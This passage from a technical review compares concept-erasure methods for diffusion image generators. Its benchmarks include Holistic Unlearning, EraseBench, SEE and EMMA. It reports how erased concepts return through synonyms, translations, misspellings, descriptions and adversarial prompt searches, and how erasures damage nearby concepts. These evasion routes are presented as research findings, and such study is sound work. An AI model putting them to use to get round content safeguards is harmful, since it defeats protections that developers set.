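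The finding also depends on a lenient measure. The pattern was less pronounced when Bui and colleagues counted only the classifier's first guess, and they acknowledge that distant concepts are also affected, though less strongly.

### Why the replacement should be a close relation but not a synonym

Many erasure methods give the model a replacement for the erased concept, and this replacement has the same role as Kong and Chaudhuri's reference prompt. Bui and colleagues compared seven replacements for each main concept in NetFive: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

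The synonym did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at erasing the target, because a model that treats "garbage truck" as "waste collection vehicle" still draws a garbage truck. Unrelated replacements erased the target but did about as much damage as the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for "English springer", still harmed the related breeds. Close relations, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck", gave the best preservation in all five groups. This is probably because turning one spaniel into another changes the weights less than turning it into something without a dog, and other prompts use the same weights.

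Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for such a replacement during training. It uses a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖new prediction for the target − old prediction for the replacement‖² + λ × ‖new prediction for the replacement − old prediction for the replacement‖²

Training changes the model to lower this loss, while the search changes the replacement to raise it. The search moves away from synonyms because a synonym's old prediction is close to the target's, which makes the first part of the loss low. The second part is high for a concept that the edit is damaging, usually one closely related to the target because damage is local. Training then protects that concept by lowering the second part. The search covers only the 100 concepts closest to the target in a chosen vocabulary, and the result can be a blend of several.

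Replacing a name with a near-synonym can make erasure much less effective. When the search used a ChatGPT list of things similar to each target, it replaced "church" with concepts such as "chapel" and "shrine". Across five erased objects, the classifier failed to recognise the target in only 41.8% of pictures, compared with 93.5% when the search used the classifier's own category names. Preservation was similar, at 96.5% with the ChatGPT list and 94.4% with the category names.

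### Results on synonyms

Bui and colleagues also tested the direction for which the Eiffel Tower experiment has no figures, from an erased name to its synonyms. They collected candidates from ChatGPT, a thesaurus and image searches, and made pictures from each with the unedited model. They kept a candidate only if the classifier listed the target among its five best guesses for more than half of the pictures. These are some of the rates before any edit:

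| Prompt | Target is the first guess | Target is among the five best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| "church" | 84.4% | 100% |
| "cathedral" | 50.0% | 100% |
| "basilica" | 32.5% | 100% |
| "garbage truck" | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| "waste collection vehicle" | 97.5% | 100% |
| "chain saw" | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| "power saw" | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| "English springer" | 92.4% | 97.8% |
| "Welsh springer spaniel" | 2.5% | 72.5% |

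The last entry is debatable because a Welsh springer spaniel is a different breed. The test treats it as a synonym that the edit should block, but a developer who wanted to erase only English springers would count it as an out-of-scope neighbour.

In each of four experiments, Bui and colleagues erased five of ten objects by name and then prompted the edited model with synonyms of all ten. They compared AGE with ESD and three other methods. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula. Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) combines such a formula with a small trained module for each target, and Concept Ablation retrains the model. The remaining rates below are calculated from their results, with an object counted as present if it is among the classifier's five best guesses.

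| Method | Remaining rate for the erased names | Remaining rate for their synonyms | Synonyms of the other objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.00 | 0.01 | 43.8% |
| MACE | 0.02 | 0.17 | 73.3% |
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.20 | 62.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.03 | 0.35 | 80.3% |
| AGE | 0.04 | 0.41 | 90.0% |

The classifier recognised 92.5% of the synonym pictures before the edit, so AGE did very little damage to objects it should have left alone. But it failed to block about two fifths of the pictures that synonyms of its targets used to produce. UCE blocked nearly all such pictures but ruined more than half of those it should have preserved. ESD did worse than MACE on all three measures. Among the other four methods, the better a method blocked synonyms, the worse it preserved other objects.

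This is hard to predict from the results on names. AGE and Concept Ablation both had remaining rates below 0.05 for the erased names, but their rates for synonyms were about ten times as high. Lenient scoring might explain part of AGE's rate for synonyms, since a church that has turned into a similar building could still have "church" among the classifier's five best guesses. It can't be the main cause, because the rate is still 0.36 if only the first guess counts. Bui and colleagues judge AGE the best overall, which is reasonable for a developer who cares most about preservation. UCE or MACE might be better for blocking dangerous or illegal pictures.

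### Protecting the target's siblings

AGE finds the replacement while it edits the model. In *SELECT*, Zhang and colleagues choose the replacement beforehand, along with a list of neighbours to protect. They use a language model to propose "sibling exclusive concepts", which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features. For example, a dachshund is a sibling of a corgi, and an excavator is a sibling of a garbage truck.

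Two automatic checks then sort the candidates. The first discards those that strongly evoke words associated with the target. If the target is "blood", the associated words might be "red", "wound" and "stain". Zhang and colleagues worry that such words can bring a target back even when the prompt doesn't name it. In the second check, a language model rates how natural ordinary prompts sound with the candidate in place of the target. The best candidate becomes the replacement, and the next best become concepts that the erasure method should leave unchanged. For "cat", the replacement was "dog", and the protected neighbours were raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves.

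Their comparison of replacements gave results consistent with those of Bui and colleagues. Replacing the target with a near-synonym reduced its presence in the pictures by only 4%, compared with 16% for siblings and 25% for unrelated concepts. The damage to close neighbours was 1.4%, 2.3% and 4.5% respectively. Siblings also removed more of the target than the empty prompt and broad categories did, and damaged close neighbours less.

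In a 2026 revision of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report a test of synonyms. They erased nine targets, one at a time, with an existing method called SPEED and compared three choices of replacement. Before erasure, a classifier recognised the target in 98.3% of pictures made from its name and 94.6% of those made from synonyms.

| Replacement | Target recognised from its name | Target recognised from synonyms | Close neighbours still recognised |
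|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| "Ground" | 35.6% | 44.1% | 91.6% |
| Chosen by SELECT | 0.5% | 7.6% | 92.5% |

With SELECT, the remaining rate for synonyms was 0.08 (7.6 ÷ 94.6). Erasure worked less well than average for some names. Pictures made from synonyms of "garbage truck", such as "refuse truck", still showed a garbage truck 22% of the time.

With the two fixed replacements, synonyms were only slightly better than the names at producing the target, so the main weakness of these replacements was that they failed to erase the target even under its own name. It is also unclear how much of SELECT's advantage comes from the replacement itself, because SELECT protected close neighbours during the edit, while the other two versions protected unrelated things such as pianos and toasters.

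Choosing siblings separately for each target becomes harder as the number of targets grows. When Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once, some of the siblings proposed for one person were also among the 100 to be erased, so the team had to replace the individual lists of protected siblings with one shared list.

### Removing related words with a graph

In *GrOCE*, Han, Ge and colleagues (2025) edit the user's prompt before the model generates an image, and leave the model's weights unchanged. They represent the text encoder's vocabulary as a graph that links two words if their embeddings are similar enough. The similarity required for each word depends on how much the similarities around that word vary.

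To erase "bear", the software considers every word within two steps of it. It scores each one by how strongly an influence starting at "bear" would spread to it, so a word connected by several routes scores higher than one connected by a single weak route. The eight highest-scoring words join "bear" in a cluster, which might include "grizzly" and "panda". The software then scores each word of the user's prompt against the cluster, deletes those above a threshold and sends the rest to the image generator.

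In effect, this is a word filter that generates its list automatically and deletes the matching words without refusing the request. It needs no training, and preparing ten targets took 1.73 seconds. But people who run the model themselves can bypass it, as they can any other filter.

Han and colleagues tested the method on cartoon characters and artistic styles. When they erased Snoopy, a score for how well the pictures matched his name fell from 28.63 to 16.92, the lowest of the five methods they compared. For Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, the FID between the pictures before and after the edit was exactly zero. Han and colleagues attribute this to the graph's precision. A simpler explanation is that the software found nothing to delete in those prompts, so the unchanged model received the same words and produced the same pictures.

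Without the step of choosing a cluster, Snoopy's score fell further, to 14.51, but the FID for the other characters rose from zero to 426.74 because the software deleted far too much.

These comparisons use prompts that name the characters and artists, so they don't measure how well the cluster covers synonyms. Deleting words also seems poorly suited to a prompt like "A painting of starry night." To keep Van Gogh's style out of that picture, the software would have to remove "starry" or "night", and it would probably then remove the same words from a prompt for a photograph of a campsite on a starry night.

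## Translations and lookalikes in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

The synonym tests on Stable Diffusion used only English. Translating a prompt into Spanish or German changes nearly every word, so an erasure tied to English wording might fail. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, and also tested how much erasing a concept damages similar ones. They used seven methods to erase 33 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: ten celebrities, the styles of ten artists, ten cartoon and video-game characters, and three kinds of offensive content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). They erased the celebrities, styles and characters one at a time, but the three kinds of offensive content together.

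Bui and colleagues had also compared four of the methods, ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each picture away from the target's name during generation. Selective Amnesia retrains the model on substitute pictures and penalises changes to weights that matter for other concepts. It took about 476 hours on one graphics card, while the slowest of the other methods took about two and a half hours. Receler adds a small module and trains it towards the same goal as ESD.

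### The prompts and the detectors

For each concept, a language model listed 15 attributes, such as clothing, surroundings and facial expression, and then wrote about 10,000 prompts that combined up to three of them. One prompt puts Pikachu, the Pokémon character, in a medieval knight's armour. Moon and colleagues wanted variety partly because people can describe a concept with synonyms, but their sample prompts for celebrities, artists and characters all contain the target's name. The English results for these targets therefore mainly show whether an erasure still works when the name appears with other content. The prompts for violence instead describe a scene, such as the bombing of a city, without the word "violent".

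A language model translated 1,000 of the prompts for each concept into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese. The names of celebrities and artists stay the same in all five languages, so translation changes only the words around them. The translated prompts for offensive content are a harder test because hardly any of the original words remain.

To measure preservation, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary entries with the highest CLIP scores for each target and made ten pictures of each entry, with prompts such as "a photo of banana". CLIP is a pair of encoders that scores how well a text matches a picture, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder belongs to the same family.

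There were too many pictures to check by eye, so the researchers automated the checks. For celebrities, they used a face detector with a stated accuracy of 98%. For offensive content, they used a classifier that flags inappropriate pictures of any kind. For characters and styles, they gave a vision-language model the new picture and three that the unedited model had made from the same prompt, and asked whether the new picture showed the same target.

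In a separate check, this last detector recognised 83.2% of pictures of five Disney characters and 82.5% of pictures in five broad styles, such as Impressionism. It wrongly found a character in 1.5% of other pictures and a style in 4.7%. Its misses barely affect the remaining rate, because they lower the counts before and after the edit in roughly the same proportion. False alarms matter more when an erasure works well. After ESD, for example, the detector found the erased style in 3.1% of pictures from translated prompts, and all of those could be false alarms.

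### Results in English and in translation

These are the averages over the four categories:

| Method | Target drawn from English prompts | Target drawn from translated prompts | Nearby words drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 48.9% | 59.2% |
| SLD | 22.8% | 8.6% | 50.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 19.8% | 52.8% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 6.9% | 26.0% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 11.6% | 53.5% |
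| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 2.8% | 31.6% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.2% | 30.6% |

The unedited model often fails to interpret translated prompts correctly, so it draws the target less often, which makes every erasure method seem to work better in translation. For example, after Concept Ablation, Mickey Mouse appeared in 45.9% of pictures from English prompts and 21.2% from Italian ones. But the unedited model drew him from 84.1% of the English prompts and only 34.2% of the Italian ones, possibly because Italians call him Topolino. The rate after erasure was 0.55 of the unedited model's rate in English and 0.62 in Italian, so the erasure worked slightly less well in Italian.

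The next table gives the remaining rates by category, with English first and translation second.

| Method | Celebrities | Styles | Characters | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.33 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.21 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| ESD | 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| UCE | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
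| Selective Amnesia | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Receler | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.42 / 0.31 |
| MACE | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.94 |

Two errors in the published figures affect this table. For SLD and MACE, the French, German and Italian results for characters are copies of the results for styles, so the translated rates for characters come only from Spanish and Portuguese. For offensive content, the paper's summary gives the unedited model a translated rate of 32.2%, but the detailed results for the three kinds average 37.7%. The table uses the detailed results.

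Translation raised the remaining rate in only three of the 28 comparisons, and one of those increases, for Concept Ablation on characters, was tiny. Moon and colleagues don't explain why translated prompts so seldom produce the erased concept. Most of the names stay the same in translation, so an erasure that responds to the name can still work. Stable Diffusion may also represent a translated description only faintly, so a fairly weak edit could be enough to suppress it.

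The largest proportional increase was for Concept Ablation on celebrities, from 3.5% of the original rate in English to 19% in translation. Most of the increase came from Taylor Swift, whose remaining rate rose from 0.03 to 0.57, and Tom Cruise, whose rate rose from 0.01 to 0.62. The average for the other eight rose only from 0.04 to 0.08. The two names hadn't changed in translation, so the foreign words around them must have weakened the erasure. The same thing happened in Kong and Chaudhuri's bird generator, where nonsense around the word "yellow" brought the colour back. Concept Ablation's erasure of Ariana Grande held in all five languages, so the average over ten celebrities doesn't reliably predict the result for any one of them.

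In the detailed results, MACE removed almost no offensive content when prompts were translated (a remaining rate of 0.94), although it had removed nearly half in English. The summary figures for translation, 32.2% before the edit and 35.4% after it, would instead mean that erasure had made such pictures more common. MACE may have failed in translation because it depends on lists of English words for this category. The detector may also have contributed. This version of MACE badly damaged the model's pictures for ordinary captions, and a classifier that flags anything inappropriate might flag distorted pictures too. That would fit the similar rates after the edit in English (34.4%) and in translation (35.4%).

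Hostile prompts had the opposite effect to translation, raising the remaining rate above its level in ordinary English for all seven methods. Moon and colleagues used an automated search to find word sequences that CLIP places close to the target, and measured the remaining rate relative to the unedited model's results on the same sequences. The rate rose from 0.13 to 0.22 for Receler and from 0.39 to 0.51 for UCE. The search is designed to find words that lead back to the target, whereas translation changes the words without regard to the erasure.

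### Pikachu, bananas and lemons

Blocking Pikachu thoroughly can also make a model worse at drawing similar things. Moon and colleagues picked eight of the 100 nearby words by hand, four for other characters and four for things with a similar colour or shape. Six of the eight are listed below, with the number of correct pictures out of ten.

| Prompt | Before the edit | After UCE | After Receler |
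|---|---|---|---|
| "banana" | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| "lemon" | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| "yellow bird" | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| "bunny" | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| "minion" | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| "mickey" | 9 | 5 | 0 |

After MACE, the sample bananas came out in the wrong colour, which suggests that erasing Pikachu also removed some of the model's ability to produce yellow. Moon and colleagues conclude that erasure affects any concept close to the target in CLIP's embeddings, but the full set of 100 words doesn't support such a general rule. All 100 were close to Pikachu by that measure, yet the model kept 98% of its original accuracy on them after UCE and 69% after Receler. On the eight chosen words, the figures were 81% and 12%. So bananas and lemons are unusually bad cases, and a shared colour may matter more than overall distance in the embeddings.

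Over the whole benchmark, Receler has the best coverage and UCE the best preservation. Receler left 13% of the original rate in English but kept only 53% of the accuracy on nearby words, while UCE left 39% and kept 90%. That trade-off nearly disappears for characters, where UCE left 5% and kept 87%, while Receler left 4% and kept 64%. There is therefore little reason to prefer Receler for erasing a character such as Pikachu. Receler is much better at erasing artists' styles, leaving only 6% of them in place, while UCE left more than half.

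UCE can still wrongly erase particular neighbours. After it erased Mickey Mouse, none of the ten pictures for "minnie mouse" showed her, compared with nine before the edit. But a developer responding to a complaint from Disney would probably want Minnie Mouse removed too.

### Lookalikes and pairs in EraseBench

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) studied such neighbours more systematically in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, using a new test set called EraseBench. They applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Moon and colleagues also compared four of these, and the fifth, AdvUnlearn, trains the model against hostile prompts. In one part, they erased an object such as "cat" and prompted for synonyms ("kitten", "tabby") and lookalikes ("tiger", "cheetah"). In another, they erased half of a familiar pair, such as the sun from "sun and moon", and prompted for the other half. Each part had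 ten targets, and they used CLIP to judge whether each picture matched its prompt.

| Method | Synonyms still recognised | Lookalikes still recognised | Other half of the pair still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 68.3% | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 50.5% | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 39.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| MACE | 37.7% | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| Receler | 20.0% | 65.4% | 57.5% |

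The synonyms should disappear and the other two groups should survive. Receler again had the best coverage and UCE the best preservation, but the methods in between don't show a consistent trade-off. Receler blocked far more synonyms than ESD and was no worse on lookalikes. Receler did most damage to the other halves of pairs. The sun and the moon don't look much alike but often appear together in captions, so a neighbour can be at risk even if it doesn't resemble the blocked concept.

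The result for UCE conflicts with Bui and colleagues' finding that it blocked nearly all synonyms but badly damaged other objects. Here it blocked only about a quarter of the synonym pictures and did almost no damage. One likely reason is that Bui and colleagues erased five objects at once, while Amara and colleagues erased one at a time. A ranking of methods may therefore not hold when the number of targets changes.

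It may not hold for a different detector either. For a smaller set of targets, Amara and colleagues asked a vision-language model questions about the pictures, including whether the requested object was there. On lookalikes, the unedited model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. AdvUnlearn scored slightly higher than UCE, although it was 18 percentage points behind when measured with CLIP.

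People noticed the damage too. Eleven participants compared pairs of pictures, one from the unedited model and one from an edited model, showing concepts that should have survived the edit. They generally found the unedited model's pictures higher in quality and less distorted, even when the edit was made with UCE.

Amara and colleagues tried protecting lookalikes during the edit, as *SELECT* does with a target's siblings. When they erased "cat" and protected tigers, panthers and other similar animals, the pictures of those animals improved but kept some distortions. As they protected more of these animals, the model gradually began to draw cats again. They show this in sample pictures, without counts. Erasing a target's synonyms along with it worked better. Pictures of lookalikes then scored 78.3% for freedom from visual flaws, compared with 71.9% when they erased the target alone.

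*EMMA*, a larger benchmark by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), supports the finding about lookalikes. It covers 206 targets, and most of the five methods preserved concepts similar to the target less well than randomly chosen ones.

### Other scripts and newer models

Translation has received much less attention. Wei and colleagues' comparison of what 19 earlier methods and benchmarks measured has no category for language. The five languages Moon and colleagues used all use the Latin alphabet and are related to English, so the results are weak evidence about Arabic, Hindi or Chinese.

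Such a test would be hard to interpret with Stable Diffusion. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) prompted unedited models with 193 everyday nouns in seven languages and measured how closely the pictures resembled those for the English word. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, English scored 69 against itself, Spanish 46, German 40, Japanese and Indonesian 34, Chinese 26 and Hebrew 24. Several models produced outdoor scenes that looked vaguely like Israel when prompted with Hebrew words, including the one for "dog".

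*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) translated a set of unsafe prompts into Chinese and tested them on seven unedited image generators. Two diffusion models scored zero for unsafe content on every prompt, but only because they couldn't interpret Chinese and produced damaged or unrelated pictures. For these two models, the share of unsafe content remaining after an erasure would be undefined, because the starting rate is zero. The other five generators, which are built around multimodal language models, understood the prompts and were more at risk of producing unsafe images.

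Newer open models have become better at following prompts in languages other than English. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested HiDream-O1-Image and FLUX.2-dev in English and Chinese, but left out Hindi and Thai because both models followed them less reliably. A Chinese prompt could now be a practical way around an erasure trained in English, but neither of these 2026 studies shows whether it would work, because both examined models without erasures.

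Results from related systems give some reason to worry that translated prompts can get past a block. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that when a language model unlearned facts in English, the unlearning also worked for Hindi in Latin letters but failed for Hindi in its own script. In *Going PLACES* (2026), about 25% of the image prompts that a text filter flagged as unsafe in English passed as safe in versions that mixed English with another language.

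Erasure methods don't always transfer to newer models. Han and colleagues' word-deleting filter does, because it changes only the prompt. They tested it on two versions of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX.1-schnell, using 80 template prompts about Pikachu and three other characters, and report a similar balance of erasure and preservation on all three models. Methods that edit a model's weights are harder to transfer. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied older methods such as ESD directly to Z-Image, which processes the prompt and the picture as one sequence with the same weights. The model produced only noise, because any change that suppressed a word also disrupted the picture.

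Jiang and colleagues also tried finding the target word in the prompt and setting to zero the activations through which it influences the picture. This removed the Eiffel Tower when the prompt spelled its name correctly, but the tower reappeared when the name was misspelled "Eiffle". Their own method returns to editing weights, but uses the edited weights only to process text and keeps the original weights for the picture.

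## Category members and combined descriptions in the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark

A synonym or translation means the same thing as the target, so an edit that blocks one should block the other. A category member, such as an ambulance when the target is "vehicle", is only one kind of the target, and a prompt for it doesn't contain the target word. A longer description such as "small red car" does contain the erased word "car", but the other words can weaken the erasure. When the target is itself a description, such as "red car", erasing it should not affect red buses or green cars, although each shares a word with the target.

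Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE) to test these cases. They took 79 objects from COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and grouped them into 11 categories such as vehicles, animals and food. They then described each object by size (small, medium or large), colour (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). A prompt can also leave out any of the three, which gives four options for each:

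prompts per object = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

The full set has 5,056 prompts, from a plain "car" to a "small red wooden car".

Saha and colleagues applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and Semi-Permeable Membrane (SPM). RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit several times to erase more thoroughly. The researchers made four pictures from each prompt, classified them with CLIP, and also asked three vision-language models questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Results from the four models largely agreed, and the figures below come from CLIP. Tests of four of the methods on two later versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar results.

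### Members of an erased category

After Saha and colleagues erased a category by name, models could still generate most of its members. They erased "vehicle", for example, then prompted for cars, buses and bicycles, with and without attributes, and counted the pictures that still contained a vehicle. In seven of the 11 categories, more than 80% of the pictures still showed the erased category, for every method. The table gives the range across the six methods for some of the categories, with remaining rates calculated from the same figures.

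| Erased category | Still present before the edit | Still present after the edit | Remaining rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7% | 91.6% to 95.4% | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Animal | 92.6% | 89.7% to 94.8% | 0.97 to 1.02 |
| Furniture | 97.0% | 89.4% to 97.0% | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Food | 94.3% | 87.9% to 93.8% | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Accessory | 91.7% | 75.4% to 81.6% | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Indoor | 86.0% | 57.4% to 62.2% | 0.67 to 0.72 |
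| Kitchen | 94.5% | 58.9% to 66.1% | 0.62 to 0.70 |

The lowest rates come from labels that don't really name a kind of object, such as "kitchen", which includes forks, and "indoor", which includes books, scissors and teddy bears. The edits had almost no effect on members that clearly belong to their category, as cars do to vehicles.

Erasing a single object by name worked much better on longer descriptions of that object. Over all 64 prompts, the target appeared in 92.7% of pictures before the edit and in 23.1% (RECE) to 34.4% (SPM) afterwards, giving remaining rates of 0.25 to 0.37. Failures were more common when the description was further from the bare name. With "bird" erased, for instance, the models stopped drawing a bird when prompted for "a bird" but still drew one when prompted for a red bird.

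The results also vary a lot between objects. Saha and colleagues list forks as easy to erase and cars as hard, but the unedited model drew a fork in only 37% of the pictures that should have shown one. Dividing by the unedited model's rate narrows the gap but doesn't close it. For RECE, the remaining rate is 0.35 for forks and 0.71 for cars.

A developer can also erase the longer descriptions themselves. Saha and colleagues found that erasing the variants of "couch" one after another blocked couches more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. That comparison measures only how often couches appear, so it doesn't show how dozens of successive edits affect other furniture.

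### The blue couch

Suppose the target is "blue couch". Of the 64 couch prompts, 16 contain "blue", because size and material still have four options each. Those 16 are in scope, while the other 48, including "couch" and "red couch", are out of scope, as is "blue chair". The edit has to take effect only when both words describe the same object, because weakening the model's response to "couch" or "blue" alone would also damage its response to "red couch" or "blue chair", respectively.

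In the sample pictures, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. The shared colour may not fully explain this, because the models also failed to draw a red clock after "large bed" was erased, though the two phrases share no words. These are individual examples without counts.

If the erasure target is just "couch", the colour can end up on another object. When a prompt combined a blue couch with a potted plant, an edited model made the plant blue. Saha and colleagues call this attribute leakage. They measured it with prompts that named two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one. The unedited model put the attribute on the other object in 35.0% of pictures. After erasure, this rose to between 52.1% (UCE) and 61.1% (SPM).

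They also report results by attribute type for four of the methods, and conclude that size leaks the most. Size has the highest rates after erasure, at 67% to 76%, but it was already at 55% before erasure. Colour rose more, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

The model's attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences, suggest how leakage happens. In one example, "wooden" mainly influenced a bench before the edit. After the researchers erased "bench", the influence of "wooden" moved to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

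Leakage can occur even when the erasure fails. With "couch" erased, 58% to 66% of pictures still showed the large couch the prompt asked for. The share in which a doughnut from the same prompt came out large rose from 32% to between 74% and 83%.

### Should an ambulance survive the erasure of "vehicle"?

Saha and colleagues count it as a failure whenever the edited model can still draw a member of the blocked category. The argument is that an ambulance is a vehicle, so a model that draws ambulances can still draw vehicles. On this view, the target is a set of possible pictures that the word "vehicle" only labels. The developer then has to specify the whole set, with a list or a hierarchy of kinds, and test the edit on members that the training didn't name. Prompts that produce vehicles without mentioning any, such as one for a busy street, are also in scope.

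The opposite answer is reasonable if the developer objects to what the general word produces. For example, "vehicle" on its own might keep producing tanks, and the developer might want to change that without affecting prompts for ambulances. The target is then a phrase. The block should also cover synonyms such as "conveyance", and the preservation test should check that prompts for ambulances still work.

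Averaged over the 11 categories, members appeared in 91.7% of pictures before the ESD edit and 84.3% after it, a relative drop of 8%. This small drop counts against ESD if the edit should also remove category members, but in its favour if they should stay.

Many real targets fall between these two answers. A studio making a game set in ancient Rome might erase "vehicle" to keep out modern traffic. It would want to remove ambulances but keep chariots, and no single category word separates the two. The studio would have to give examples of what should change and what should not, as Mitchell and colleagues do when they train an editor for language models.

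*Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes HGSS, a method that changes the embeddings of each prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. HGSS looks up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind. If the target is "mammal" and the prompt mentions a poodle, HGSS finds that a poodle is a mammal and subtracts the poodle's direction from the embeddings. A separate rule keeps it from mistaking a baseball bat for the animal and removing it.

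On the SEE categories, HGSS reduced the average share of pictures that still showed members of the blocked category to 10.0%, a remaining rate of 0.11. Semantic Surgery, the method it builds on, selects words by the similarity of their embeddings and reduced the share to 29.5%. But HGSS scored only 30.0% for preserving related objects, and Semantic Surgery 31.2%. The six methods that Saha and colleagues tested scored between 53% and 67%, though Dai and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the preserved objects differed. The Roman game would probably lose its chariots, since they are also vehicles.

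A hierarchy is less helpful when the target is a member of a category, such as "rose". A prompt for "a flower" may still produce a rose, but blocking the word "flower" would also remove tulips.

### Descriptions that never name the subject

A prompt can also leave out both the name and the category. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* tested image generators from which Nintendo's Mario had not been erased, and reported in 2024 that most of them drew him when asked for a "video game plumber".

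Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, tested such a description of Mario after erasing him with AP, a method that retrains the model on the target's name while protecting the concepts most at risk of damage. Their prompt describes a short Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache and blue overalls. It never contains "Mario", but it mentions Nintendo and the Mushroom Kingdom, where the games take place, so it is a fairly strong hint.

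A vision-language model rated how closely each picture resembled Mario, on a scale the researchers converted to percentages. The average was 12.7% across five kinds of prompt. Four of these named him, and the fifth, which only described him, averaged 38.1%. If the five kinds count equally, the prompts with his name averaged about 6%.

Pham and colleagues then trained on 20 varied prompts, such as "A photo of Mario fighting", instead of the bare name. The same calculation gives about 2% for prompts with Mario's name, a fall of nearly two thirds. The score for the description, which doesn't name him, fell only from 38.1% to 33.8%, perhaps because all the training prompts contained "Mario". The comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it gives no remaining rate.

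The EMMA benchmark does allow that calculation. For each of the 79 COCO objects, Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT write synonyms and descriptions that avoid the name. One describes a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail that is eager for a walk. These are the remaining rates for three of the methods, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Name | Synonyms | Short descriptions | Long descriptions |
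|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ESD | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| UCE | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

MACE removed nearly every object requested by name but left more than a third of those requested by a long description. Of the three methods, UCE removed the fewest objects requested by name and the most requested by a long description, so a test on names alone would have ranked the methods in the wrong order for blocking long descriptions.

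Celebrities seem much safer in the same benchmark, but even the unedited model drew a recognisable match in only 4% of pictures from short descriptions and 7.5% from long ones.

An edit based on a character's name can sometimes also affect prompts that refer to the character in other ways. *SHIFT* (2026) tested a method that steers a model's internal activations away from Snoopy, using a direction calculated for his name. With the prompt "Charlie Brown's dog", the pictures' CLIP score for "Snoopy" fell from 24.6 to 17.0, and two similar phrases produced drops of about the same size. With his name in the prompt, the score fell from 28.0 to 14.4. But all three phrases identify him through his owner, comic strip or creator. A list of visual features, like the one for Mario, would be a harder test.

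*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) found that some models with "horse" erased still drew horses when the prompt mentioned only related things, such as a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack. Methods that prevented this also visibly damaged pictures of donkeys and zebras.

One way around the problem is to check the picture instead of the prompt. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) predicts the finished image at two points while a diffusion model is making it, and runs a detector on each prediction. If the detector finds the target concept, the software steers the rest of the process towards a replacement. Meng, Peng and colleagues report that most of the concepts they tested then appeared in under 5% of pictures. The result depends on what the detector can recognise rather than directly on the prompt's wording.

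### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

Sometimes the parts of a picture are harmless and only the combination is unwanted. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a child drinking beer. The edit should block that scene but still allow pictures of children and pictures of beer. Its method, TRUST, looks for the neurons most involved in the combination and retrains only those, to limit the damage to the model's ability to draw each part on its own.

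*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, CoGFD, which aims to block different combinations of concepts that express the same theme. For example, a ban on "child drinking beer" should also cover a toddler with a glass of wine. CoGFD uses a language model to build a graph of combinations that share a theme, then edits the image generator to separate the visual features that occur together in them. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, with less harm to the individual concepts.

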